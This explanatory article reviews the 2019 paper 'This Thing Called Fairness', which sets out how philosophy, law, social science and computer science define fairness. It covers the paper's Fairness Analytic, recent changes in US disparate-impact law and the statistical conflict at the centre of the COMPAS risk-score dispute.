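# "This Thing Called Fairness": a 2019 paper on what different disciplines mean by fairness in computer systems

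## Where the paper came from and what it claims

*This Thing Called Fairness* is a research paper about the trouble that arises when people from different professions use the word "fairness" to judge software. Deirdre Mulligan, Joshua Kroll, Nitin Kohli and Richmond Wong, all then at the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in November 2019 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. Their central claim is that philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists attach different ideas to the word, so two people who think they disagree about whether a system is fair may be answering different questions.

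Suppose a court uses software to score defendants. A lawyer who asks whether this is fair may want to know whether a defendant can see the information behind the score and challenge it. A statistician may want to know whether the software makes mistakes equally often for black and white defendants. Each can be right about their own question and still think the other has missed the point. In the experience of Mulligan and colleagues, scholars in this position often fall back on their own discipline's methods, believing that its kind of rigour will persuade the others. "This Thing Called Fairness" attributes part of the public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of re-arrest, to this kind of confusion. It proposes the Fairness Analytic, a table of questions for finding out what someone means by "fairness" in a given case.

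### The authors and the Berkeley working group

The four authors have different academic backgrounds. Mulligan was a clinical professor at Berkeley's law school before joining the School of Information in 2008, according to the biography published with Mulligan's talk at the US National Science Foundation. Kroll is a computer scientist whose Princeton doctoral thesis was about making algorithms accountable. Kohli took a first degree in mathematics and statistics, according to Kohli's biography, before moving on to data science and information studies. Wong works on human-computer interaction and on "values in design", the study of how social values end up in technical products.

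The authors write that three of them belonged to a two-year interdisciplinary effort at the university on fairness and opacity in algorithmic systems. They don't name it in that passage, but it was almost certainly Berkeley's Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Working Group (AFOG), whose members they thank in the acknowledgements. Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz (2018), in *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop*, describe AFOG as a group of faculty, postdocs and graduate students at the School of Information. Jenna Burrell and Mulligan directed it, it met every two weeks during the 2017–18 academic year, and a gift from Google's Trust & Safety division paid for it. Kroll sat on one of the workshop's panels and co-wrote the report on another. AFOG matches the effort in subject, university and people, but the workshop report dates from August 2018, too early to confirm that the effort lasted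 two years.

Some of the 2019 paper's outlook had already appeared in that workshop. The panel on technical "fixes" agreed that no single mathematical solution could account for fairness, and that fairness belongs to the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines, not just the software. One panelist argued that a "fair" algorithm cannot repair an unfair system around it, using the example of algorithms that help judges decide whether to hold someone before trial. The method for sorting out the different meanings of "fairness" came from earlier work on privacy, not from the workshop.

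### From a privacy tool to a fairness tool

In 2016 Mulligan had taken the same approach to privacy, with the philosopher Colin Koopman and with Nick Doty. In *Privacy is an essentially contested concept*, Mulligan, Koopman and Doty (2016) argued that endless disputes over what privacy means are inherent to the concept and useful, because they let it change as technology and society change. Instead of a definition they proposed an "analytic", a set of dimensions along which uses of the word can differ, such as what the privacy is for and who might violate it.

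In the National Science Foundation talk, Mulligan said that the ambiguity of privacy gives people an excuse to disregard privacy claims, since they can call the idea too vague to legislate or build for. The privacy analytic was supposed to remove that excuse while leaving the meaning of privacy open to argument. "This Thing Called Fairness" says that experience with this earlier tool was part of the reason for building a similar one for fairness.

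Two conference tutorials in 2018 came in between. The first was in February at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency now called FAccT. Kohli, Kroll and their Berkeley colleague Renata Barreto taught a session called "A Shared Lexicon for Research and Practice in Human-Centered Software Systems". The day's programme lists it directly after Arvind Narayanan's "21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics", in the same room and track, "Translating to Social Science". The word "lexicon" suggests that the group was still thinking mainly in terms of definitions. This would fit the paper's account, in which the authors began with an overview of definitions and only later decided that people needed questions to ask across disciplines.

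By December 2018 the emphasis had moved to what definitions of fairness leave out. Kroll, Kohli and Mulligan (2018) taught a tutorial called *Common Pitfalls for Studying the Human Side of Machine Learning* at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. One of their slides reads "Definitions are unhelpful (but you still need them)". According to the abstract on the NeurIPS site, computer scientists had produced many definitions of fairness, several of which capture a natural intuition, but none captures everything other people mean by the word. For instance, a definition based only on the statistics of a model's outputs leaves out the procedures that policymaking and the courts rely on for fairness.

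The tutorial illustrated this with an exercise about an invented company, Xcorp, that uses social media data to predict whether a babysitter is likely to abuse drugs or to be aggressive or disrespectful. Xcorp shows the hiring parent a rating from 1 to 5, and candidates must opt in when a potential employer asks them to. Kroll and colleagues had the audience work in pairs to discuss why the tool might worry people and whom it might worry, and only then what it would mean for the system to be fair. The exercise then turned to transparency and whether explaining the scores would settle the concerns.

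The order matters because someone who begins with the people affected will probably notice that a parent cares whether the rating is accurate, while a candidate may care more about whether refusing the scan means losing the job. Measuring the rating's accuracy doesn't address the second worry. The slides cited a *Washington Post* article from the previous month about a real service of this kind. A second exercise, on police use of face recognition, was about what changes when the user is a government. The tutorials were in effect drafts of the 2019 paper, in which the authors thank participants at both conferences for comments on earlier versions of the work.

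### Why the authors refuse to pick one definition

The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the phrase "essentially contested concept" in 1956 for concepts whose proper use people permanently and reasonably dispute. Democracy and social justice are standard examples. Two people who argue over whether a country is really democratic broadly accept that they are arguing about the same thing, and may even agree on some clear examples, but each wants the word for their own side. Ordinary ambiguity is different, because someone who uses "bank" to mean a riverbank has no dispute with someone who means a financial institution. Gallie thought that arguing over a contested concept can do good even though nobody finally wins, because the argument shapes the institutions that people build in the concept's name. The University of Oregon centre CCSP stressed this benefit when it announced the privacy article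 in 2017, saying that having several ideas of privacy helps people respond to the different kinds of situation in which someone can violate it.

If fairness is a concept of this kind, a paper that declared one definition correct would only be taking a side. Mulligan and colleagues say they want to expose the differences between the disciplines' perspectives so that people can choose knowingly among them, without judging which meaning is right or merging the perspectives into one. They add that one stakeholder's view of what is fair cannot settle the matter for the others, and that views may change over time. Their position also follows a shift among researchers on technology and values, who had moved from treating values as universal and stable to studying how people work them out in particular settings.

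The 2019 paper, however, gives little argument for calling fairness essentially contested. Gallie set out seven criteria for recognising such concepts, and the 2016 paper applied each of them to privacy. The 2019 paper cites Gallie but does not apply his criteria to fairness.

That would matter less if the privacy case were secure, but Kieron O'Hara, a researcher at the University of Southampton, had challenged it at a conference in October 2018. O'Hara (2018), in *Privacy*, starts from Gallie's requirement that an essentially contested concept must name something people value. O'Hara argues that people agree such a thing is good but dispute whether a given case is an instance of it. For example, a British republican who stays seated during the national anthem denies that standing is a duty, rather than admitting to neglecting one. With privacy, people usually agree on whether they have it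 but argue about whether they want it.

O'Hara tests this by imagining a country that publishes everyone's tax returns, except that some well-connected people manage to keep theirs secret. Everyone would call that wrong, but publishing the missing returns and publishing none at all would be equally good remedies. If the state instead treated some people justly and others unjustly, nobody would propose to even things up by treating everyone unjustly. O'Hara concludes that privacy lacks the built-in approval that justice has.

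O'Hara's paper is not about fairness, so applying it to fairness is an inference. But O'Hara's example of a concept that passes the test is justice, and fairness in the everyday sense is much more like justice than like privacy. Few people would ask a court to be somewhat less fair, or would fix the unfair treatment of some defendants by treating the rest unfairly too. The main objection therefore seems not to apply to fairness, which is probably a better candidate for Gallie's label than privacy was.

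A second part of O'Hara's argument applies better to fairness. O'Hara thinks many definitions of privacy slip in a judgement about what is reasonable, which turns a real disagreement into a quarrel over words. If privacy means freedom from *unreasonable* intrusion, a company that considers its data collection reasonable can say it has not touched anyone's privacy. O'Hara would rather people agreed on a neutral description first and then argued openly about whether the thing described is acceptable. Some technical senses of "fair" can be treated this way. Two people can check and agree that a program wrongly flags two groups at the same rate, and still dispute whether that matters. Calling the property "fairness" makes that dispute harder to see.

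O'Hara nonetheless calls the 2016 analytic "very valuable", and blames much of the confusion over privacy on lawyers, psychologists, security experts and others talking past each other. Mulligan and colleagues say something close to this about fairness, and the point does not depend on Gallie. It also reveals a tension in their paper. A good glossary should end the argument if a lawyer and a statistician are merely using one word for two things, but if they are fighting over a shared ideal, it will only show them more exactly where they differ. "This Thing Called Fairness" describes terms like fairness as ambiguous and "in some instances" essentially contested, so Mulligan and colleagues evidently believe both happen, but they do not say how to tell which is happening in a particular dispute. A list of questions has some use in both kinds of dispute.

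Doing without a definition also has a drawback, which privacy scholars are still arguing over. Solove (2026) defends treating privacy as a collection of similar but distinct things with no common core. María Angel and Ryan Calo had objected that this approach gives no useful way to determine what counts as a privacy problem. Someone could raise a similar objection to an analytic for fairness, which helps people find out what they disagree about but leaves them to decide who is right.

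### What "infrastructure" means here

Mulligan and colleagues describe their tool as "infrastructure", an idea they take from social studies of technology. They mean the shared vocabularies, tools and background work that let people from different disciplines collaborate. A bridge looks permanent, but somebody chose where to put it, and it stands because people keep maintaining it. Mulligan and colleagues think the same is true of a definition of fairness. It looks settled because researchers keep publishing papers that use it and engineers keep writing code that computes it, but somebody chose it over other conceptions. They use the word "infrastructure" to draw attention to that work and to who does it.

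"This Thing Called Fairness" lists four benefits of a shared tool, though its introduction promises five. Building the tool would show how each discipline sees the problem and what solutions it might offer. Using it should reduce needless arguments caused by loose or competing definitions. It should also let researchers compare what different fields produce and see whether the pieces could fit together in one system, without having to master every discipline. According to the paper, a lack of such tools has slowed efforts to build privacy into products from the start.

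The fourth benefit is political, and it is why the authors do not want everyone just to adopt the most precise definition. Once engineers have built a particular idea of fairness into a program, people stop seeing it as a choice. The authors worry that power shifts when one discipline redefines a word to suit its own methods, and that social scientists and humanities scholars will "cede the stage to engineers and lawyers". A tool that keeps the alternatives in view should make it harder to present a contested decision as a technical detail, or to reduce a hard question to an equation. There is some tension between this benefit and the hope for fewer arguments, since a project team that sees more of its own political choices may well find more to argue about. The authors would presumably accept that, as they want better arguments and do not ask for consensus.

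### How the authors worked

The authors began with the literature of their own fields: law, statistics and applied mathematics, computer and data science, human-computer interaction, and values in design. Their reading "snowballed" into philosophy because writers in those fields kept citing the same philosophical texts. For each use of "fairness", they noted the definition and the assumptions behind it, such as whether the writer treats fairness as a state achievable through mathematics or as a continuing effort towards social justice. They discussed their findings, sorted them into categories, and revised the categories over several rounds. To choose the questions for the final tool, they worked through examples and drew on what they had seen at workshops, including AFOG's and their own NeurIPS tutorial.

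The authors did not conduct a systematic review or a user study. They give no search terms or rules for including a text, say plainly that they did not try to cover every paper on fairness, and report no trial comparing a team that used the tool with one that did not. A few clear examples from each field are enough to show that the word "fairness" has many meanings, but they give weaker support to the claim that these differences *cause* the disputes. For that claim, the authors rely mostly on their own experience of meetings where they saw disagreement and confusion, and on their reading of the COMPAS case.

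The choice of starting points also shaped the paper's findings. The home fields don't include sociology or anthropology, although social scientists are one of the main groups whose idea of fairness the paper sets out to describe.

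## What fairness means in philosophy, law, social science and computer science

Mulligan and colleagues survey the meanings of fairness in the middle of the paper. They devote several pages to philosophy and mathematics but only one paragraph to social science, although that paragraph contains the hardest challenge to the mathematics.

### Philosophy

Three traditional accounts of what makes an action right lead to three accounts of fairness. In virtue ethics, fairness is a character trait that people develop through practice, as a good referee learns to be even-handed in situations the rulebook doesn't cover. In Immanuel Kant's duty-based ethics, an act is right if it is consistent with a world in which everyone acts that way, so an official who bends a rule for a friend acts unfairly even if nobody is worse off as a result. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, and utilitarians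 in particular want the greatest total of good minus bad across everyone.

Mulligan and colleagues link virtue to the hope that a well-designed system can itself behave fairly, duty to laws that forbid particular kinds of unfairness, and utilitarianism to engineers' habit of weighing a system's correct outputs against its errors. Their argument that the utilitarian choice is always the fairest is weak. They reason that any other choice would give somebody less good and so treat that person unfairly, but the choice with the highest total can also give somebody less. If one policy gives two people 10 and 1 units of benefit and another gives them 5 each, the first has the higher total, but the person left with 1 could reasonably object. A better utilitarian argument is that everyone's good counts equally in the sum, which is a kind of impartiality.

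John Rawls's theory addresses that complaint. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it. Anyone who might end up with 1 unit has a reason to refuse the first policy. Rawls concluded that inequality is acceptable only as far as it makes the worst-off better off than they would be under strict equality.

Luck egalitarians hold that people's fortunes should depend on the choices they are responsible for and not on circumstances they can't control. By this standard, a court's risk score is unfair if it rises because of where a defendant grew up. Elizabeth Anderson replied that the point of political equality is to end the oppression that people impose on one another, not to cancel out bad luck. The two views can lead to different questions about a lending program that applies one income threshold to everybody.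 A luck egalitarian will ask whether low earners chose their situation, while someone who agrees with Anderson will ask whether other people have kept them poor.

Philosophers also disagree over whether fairness concerns who gets what (substantive justice) or how people decide it (procedural justice). John Broome's work on lotteries shows the appeal of the procedural view. If two patients have an equal claim to the only available kidney, a coin toss seems fair even though one of them gets nothing.

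### Law

US law treats unfair treatment, unfair results and unfair procedure as separate wrongs. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or marital status. A lender may not turn an applicant down for being unmarried, even if its data show that marital status correlates with credit scores. To a lawyer, the applicant has a right not to have that characteristic count against them, even if using it could improve the predictions, though a statistician may find it odd to exclude a useful variable.

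Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group caused by a neutral rule that lacks sufficient justification. A lender that decides by ZIP code applies the same rule to everybody, but some ethnic groups live mostly in certain ZIP codes, so the rule may exclude many of their members. The argument for forbidding this is that a neutral rule can exclude people as thoroughly as an open ban, and the lack of intent doesn't reduce the harm. Unequal results alone don't break the law, though. The lender has a defence if the rule serves a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

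Due process limits how governments make decisions about individuals. If a state agency uses software to end someone's disability benefits, due process may entitle that person to see the data and logic behind the decision, correct mistakes and speak at a hearing. How much procedure it requires depends on the risk of error, the harm an error would do and the cost of extra safeguards. Even a perfectly accurate program could violate due process, because due process is also meant to respect people's dignity by giving them a say.

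Lawyers also disagree about what equality before the law requires. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a law school's use of race in admissions, while Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the Constitution's equal protection clause forbids this because it classifies people by race. Mulligan and colleagues use the two opinions to illustrate a choice between remedying existing racism and colour-blindness. The contrast is slightly too simple, because the majority relied on the educational benefits of a diverse student body, not on remedying racism. Thomas did argue for colour-blindness, which has gained much more support since the paper appeared.

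### What has changed in US law since 2019

In 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court struck down affirmative action in college admissions. The ruling concerned the open use of race, not neutral rules with unequal results. President Trump extended the argument to disparate impact in an executive order of April 2025, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order's rationale was that businesses afraid of lawsuits over unequal results will use race to even the results out, so the law against disparate impact causes disparate treatment.

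In December the Department of Justice (2025) deleted disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. This ended the department's own enforcement of the standard. Private citizens had been unable to sue under those rules since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported a similar step in June, and Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, reported another in July. Education officials had mostly applied the standard to school discipline. The Federal Trade Commission, whose 2016 definition of disparate impact Mulligan and colleagues quote, has also given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

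The law behind the ZIP-code example has also changed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its credit rule in April 2026, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, compares the old and new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Since July, neutral criteria break the federal rule only if a lender deliberately uses them as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. A credit-card company that uses ZIP codes without that intention does not break the rule by doing so. A mortgage lender could still be liable, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Some state laws also still forbid disparate impact in lending. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the new rule.

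In employment, the US government is not only enforcing disparate-impact law less but has begun to redefine it. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reported a Justice Department legal opinion that the law, properly understood, bans only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". That would turn disparate impact from a separate kind of unfairness into a way of proving disparate treatment. The employment regulator has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its disparate-impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In Britain the two concepts remain separate, and lawyers call disparate treatment direct discrimination and disparate impact indirect discrimination. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook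 for civil servants, illustrate indirect discrimination with a job advertisement for native English speakers, which disadvantages people of other nationalities however fluent they are.

People who agree that only intentional discrimination is unfair can still disagree about how to recognise it. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over four selective middle schools in Maryland, as ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reported. Pupils who do well enough on a test enter a lottery, but pupils from more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need a higher score. A parent group says the district designed the policy to admit more black and Latino pupils at Asian Americans' expense, while the school system calls it "a colorblind lottery". Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans were not underrepresented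 compared with their share of applicants. The parents object that this reasoning would let a district set racial targets, meet them and avoid any inquiry into its intentions.

### Social science

The argument over colour-blindness assumes that a decision-maker could choose to ignore race. Many social scientists doubt this because they regard race as a social construct, which institutions create by sorting people into groups and treating those groups differently.

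Suppose a lender's dataset has columns for race, ZIP code, school and arrest record. An engineer who deletes the race column may worry that the other columns are "proxies" for it. A social scientist who thinks race is socially constructed will object that they are more than proxies, because where someone's family could live, which school they went to and how often the police stopped them are part of what it is to be black in the United States. On this view, a dataset without the race column still contains most of what that column referred to. The same objection applies to the common test of imagining an applicant who is identical except for race, since a person of another race would have led a different life.

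Intersectionality, an idea that Mulligan and colleagues take from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, is the claim that race, class and gender shape one another in people's experience of oppression. Suppose equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women apply for a job, and a program accepts 60% of the black men and white women but only 20% of the black women and white men. An auditor who checks race and sex separately will find no disparity, because the program accepts 40% of black applicants, white applicants, men and women. Checking all four groups would reveal the problem. But Crenshaw also argues that a black woman's experience is not a race effect plus a sex effect, so dividing the data into smaller groups may still miss what happened to her.

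Recording race is still useful, because without that data nobody could show that a lender turns away black applicants more often than others. A social scientist can use the data as a record of how institutions have classified people, without treating race as a property of each person.

### Mathematics and computer science

People can check whether an outcome meets a mathematical definition of fairness, which is the strength of such definitions, but the same outcome can meet some and fail others. The simplest definitions come from the problem of sharing a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses. Suppose Ana cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, and Ben takes the one with more chocolate, which is worth 80% of the whole cake to him. The division is *envy-free* because neither prefers the other's piece, and *proportional* because each gets at least half the cake's value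 by their own reckoning. But it isn't *equitable*, because Ben gets 80% of the value he sees in the cake and Ana gets only 50%.

People may also prefer a division that satisfies none of these definitions. According to Mulligan and colleagues, Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal found in 2017 that people may prefer shares they have negotiated to shares an algorithm has calculated to be optimally fair. Mulligan and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may be bad at expressing their preferences as numbers, in which case a better questionnaire might help the algorithm produce a division they prefer. Or they may value the negotiation itself, for the same reason that due process gives people a hearing, in which case improving the calculation would not be enough.

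Voting theorists have listed properties that a fair election should have, such as treating all votes alike, treating all candidates alike and respecting a unanimous preference. They have also proved that many voting systems cannot have all the properties that people intuitively want, although changing the assumptions sometimes avoids the problem.

Machine-learning researchers have mostly defined fairness for models that sort people, for example into those who will repay a loan and those who won't. In the table below, X is the information about a person, A is a sensitive attribute with groups a and b, Y is what actually happens (1 for repayment, 0 for default), Ŷ is the model's yes or no, and S is its score. M(x) is person x's chances of each decision, D is how much two people's chances differ, and d is how much the people themselves differ in ways that matter for the task.

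| Criterion | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | $D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x, x')$ | Similar people have similar chances. |
| Blindness | $\hat{Y} = f(X)$, with $A$ left out of $X$ | The model doesn't use the sensitive attribute. |
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$ | Each group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate. |
| Equalized odds | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for $y = 0, 1$ | False-positive and false-negative rates are the same for each group. |
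| Predictive value parity | $P(Y=y \mid \hat{Y}=y, A=a) = P(Y=y \mid \hat{Y}=y, A=b)$ for $y = 0, 1$ | A given prediction is correct equally often for each group. |
| Calibration | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b)$ | A given score corresponds to the same observed risk in each group. |

Individual fairness requires someone to decide which people count as similar, and a model that treats everyone equally badly satisfies it. Blindness to an attribute usually fails to remove its influence, because other data, such as ZIP codes, carry the same information. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley have suggested that removing a disparity in impact may require a disparity in treatment. The 2025 executive order relies on much the same observation about the law to justify abandoning disparate impact, while an engineer might take it as a reason to let the model use race.

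Demographic parity is the easiest group criterion to understand, but Mulligan and colleagues show how little it guarantees. Suppose a model accepts 80% of men on their merits, but for each woman it draws a random number from 1 to 10 and rejects her if the number is 9 or 10. The model satisfies demographic parity because it also accepts about 80% of women, even though it uses no information about any of them.

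A hypothetical example shows how the other criteria detect the problem. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, 80 of each are qualified, and the model judges the men perfectly, accepting all 80 qualified men and none of the other 20. The random draw accepts, on average, 64 of the 80 qualified women and 16 of the 20 unqualified ones. This violates equalized odds because a qualified man is certain to be accepted, while a qualified woman has only an 80% chance. It also violates predictive value parity because all the accepted men are qualified, but on average only 64 of the 80 accepted women are.

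Now suppose the model uses the random draw for the men too, so everybody has the same 80% chance. If each applicant's score is also 80%, the lottery satisfies every criterion in the table on average. Its fairness depends on what the applicants are competing for. Broome's reasoning might support a lottery for places on a popular course that all of them could benefit from. A lottery for a surgeon's licence would be absurd, and the qualified applicants who lost would have a strong complaint that none of the formulas measures.

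Mulligan and colleagues conclude that such formulas measure particular kinds of unfairness and do not define fairness. They describe the criteria as ones that "it may be unreasonable to violate", and add that some may be necessary in particular cases. The lottery supports the view that the formulas do not define fairness, since a system can pass all the tests and still be unfair. Failing one test is also not enough to show that a system is unfair, because a model generally cannot satisfy all the criteria at once when the groups have different base rates, meaning that the outcome in question is more common in one group than another. Somebody still has to argue that the test matters in that case.

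### Is discipline the right dividing line?

Many of the sharpest disagreements in the paper's survey are between members of the same profession, although its subtitle refers to "disciplinary confusion". Anderson and the luck egalitarians are all philosophers. Thomas and the *Grutter* majority were judges on the same court, interpreting the same clause. Computer scientists have produced criteria that conflict with one another. Mulligan and colleagues accept that meanings vary within communities as well as between them, though they organise the survey by field.

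Some disagreements about fairness occur within every field. A lawyer who defends disparate-impact claims and a programmer who measures demographic parity both care about results for groups, so they may understand each other better than either understands a colleague who wants the same rule applied to every individual. Leslie and colleagues organise much of their workbook by where unfairness can enter a project, such as the data, the design of the model or the way staff use its output. They also argue that most views of fairness share a core of equality and non-discrimination. That may be true, but it resolves few disagreements, since Thomas and the defenders of affirmative action both appeal to equality.

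A person's discipline still affects what they think an argument is about. When computer scientists say that blindness fails, they mean that deleting race from the data doesn't remove its influence on the results. A lawyer who shares Justice Thomas's view can accept this and still insist on blindness, because the lawyer objects to the government classifying people by race, whatever the results. "This Thing Called Fairness" describes this kind of misunderstanding. Thomas and the *Grutter* majority, by contrast, disagreed even though they understood each other well enough.

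## The Fairness Analytic and the dispute over COMPAS

Mulligan and colleagues designed the Fairness Analytic to expose misunderstandings of this kind. It has 18 named dimensions in six groups, each with a question, slightly shortened here.

| Group | Dimension | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Purpose | What is fairness for? |
| | Justification | Why should this be fair? |
| | Contrast concept | What is not fair? |
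| | Exemplar | What is an example of fairness? |
| Relationship to society | Relationship to justice | How does justice relate to fairness? |
| | Stakeholder viewpoint | Fair from whose point of view? |
| | Boundary of the system | Which system should be fair? |
| Unfairness | Action | What violates fairness? |
| | Offender | Who violates fairness? |
| | Consequences | What harm follows from unfairness? |
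| Protection | Target | What should fairness provide? |
| | Subject | For whom or what is fairness at stake? |
| Provision | Provider | Who or what should behave fairly? |
| | Mechanism | By what means (law, design, education)? |
| | Implementer | Who puts fairness into practice? |
| Context | Social practice | In what setting does fairness apply? |
| | Scope | How widely does it apply? |
| | Time | When do we measure it? |

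The paper gives sample answers. Those under "target" include an equal share for everybody, a share according to need or effort, and a right to information and participation. The protection group also has an unnamed row for stating which groups the speaker is comparing. Two people who answer the questions separately can see where they differ. For example, a lawyer and a statistician may both contrast fairness with discrimination, then find that the lawyer has been judging a court hearing and the statistician a set of scores.

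### What ProPublica and Northpointe measured

COMPAS, the paper's main test case, gives risk scores from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used them mainly to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial. In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted every score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as "higher risk".

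Of the black defendants with no new arrest, 44.85% had a higher-risk score, compared with 23.45% of the white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Of those with a new arrest, 47.72% had a low score, compared with 27.99% of the black defendants. When the reporters counted only the "high" label, the false-positive rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

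Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that a score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63% of black defendants with a higher-risk score were arrested again, compared with 59% of white defendants. Under its new name, equivant, the company objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different base rates and so led to false assertions. The company was treating a choice between two ideas of fairness as a statistical mistake, which supports the diagnosis in "This Thing Called Fairness".

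But Mulligan and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that the two sides did not disagree about the tool's performance. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends an analysis that included people with less than two years of follow-up and found COMPAS less accurate. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) reported an important problem with the two-year datasets that neither side's idea of fairness could fix, so the exact rates need some caution.

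### Why the two demands conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in false-positive rates follows from arithmetic and is not specific to COMPAS. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false-positive and false-negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of people flagged as high-risk who have a new arrest.

In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false-positive rate:

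$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p is different, FPR has to be different too. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
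| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags are arrested again, and the tool fails to flag 40% of the people who are arrested again. But among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are more than twice as likely to have been flagged as those in the other group.

To close that gap by lowering group A's false-positive rate to 17% while keeping its PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss about 74% of group A's future arrests. Chouldechova found a similar result in the Broward data, where the false-negative rate for black defendants would have to rise to around 70%. The gap would also close if a flag indicated a different risk in each group. For example, if both groups had false-positive and false-negative rates of 40%, a flag would still indicate a 60% risk in group A but only 39% in group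 B.

Chouldechova thought letting a score's meaning differ by race might sometimes be the best choice, and tried it on the Broward scores. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the reinterpreted scores were wrong equally often for both races. Their predictions were correct 59% of the time for white defendants and 69% for black defendants. County officials said they had not changed how they used COMPAS.

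Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities. They required the scores to be calibrated. They also required both groups to have the same average score, y, among people with a new arrest, and the same average score, x, among people without one. If a group's base rate is p, calibration makes its average score p as well, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). Since x and y are the same for both groups, their base rates must be equal too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and that the limit applies to human judges as much as to software.

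Broward's base rates were unequal, though less so than "This Thing Called Fairness" suggests. Mulligan and colleagues write that the arrest rate for black people was nearly twice that for white people, but ProPublica's counts give re-arrest rates of about 51% and 39%. The theorem applies to any difference in base rates, whatever its cause. Chouldechova warns that the data record arrests, not crimes, and cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

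### Comparing the answers

Mulligan and colleagues suggest that everyone in the dispute might agree on the *purpose* of fairness, which is to respect each person's individuality and dignity. The disagreement begins with the *target*. Northpointe and the courts want the tool to rate every defendant's risk in the same way. Mulligan and colleagues read ProPublica as also wanting errors to affect both races equally, and wanting defendants to have access to the information behind their scores.

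The *subject* may be only the accused, or it may include the victims of crime. A higher cutoff for detention would keep some harmless defendants out of jail, but it would also release more people who go on to commit crimes. *Stakeholder viewpoint* helps explain why each side found its own measure obvious. A judge needs a score of 7 to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled, and may object to any decision based on statistics about other people.

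"This Thing Called Fairness" says that fairness for judges means rating everyone in the same way, but the paper's own evidence doesn't fit that answer. It draws on ethnographic research by Angèle Christin, who interviewed a senior judge. The judge told her "I don't look at the numbers" and said that the same case, before the same judge, might end differently two weeks later. The judge considered that justice, which is close to the opposite of rating everyone in the same way. Anyone using the analytic would do better to ask individual judges than to fill in one answer for all of them.

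### Where the algorithm ends and the court begins

People find it harder to agree on the *boundary of the system* because they also disagree about what "algorithm" means. The computer scientist Donald Knuth uses the word for a finite series of precisely defined steps that turns inputs into outputs and that a person could in principle carry out with pencil and paper. The communications scholar Christian Sandvig uses it for the overall process, including people's decisions about what the computer should do and how to market it. The anthropologist Nick Seaver treats algorithms as cultural objects that are as much social as technical.

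Suppose COMPAS correctly computes its scores from arrest records that reflect biased policing. Someone using Knuth's definition can say that the algorithm is fine and the data are biased. Someone who agrees with Seaver can reply that the police and their records are part of the algorithm. They could agree on every fact about Broward County and still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased. Mulligan and colleagues point out that technologists can keep calling a technology neutral by drawing its boundary narrowly.

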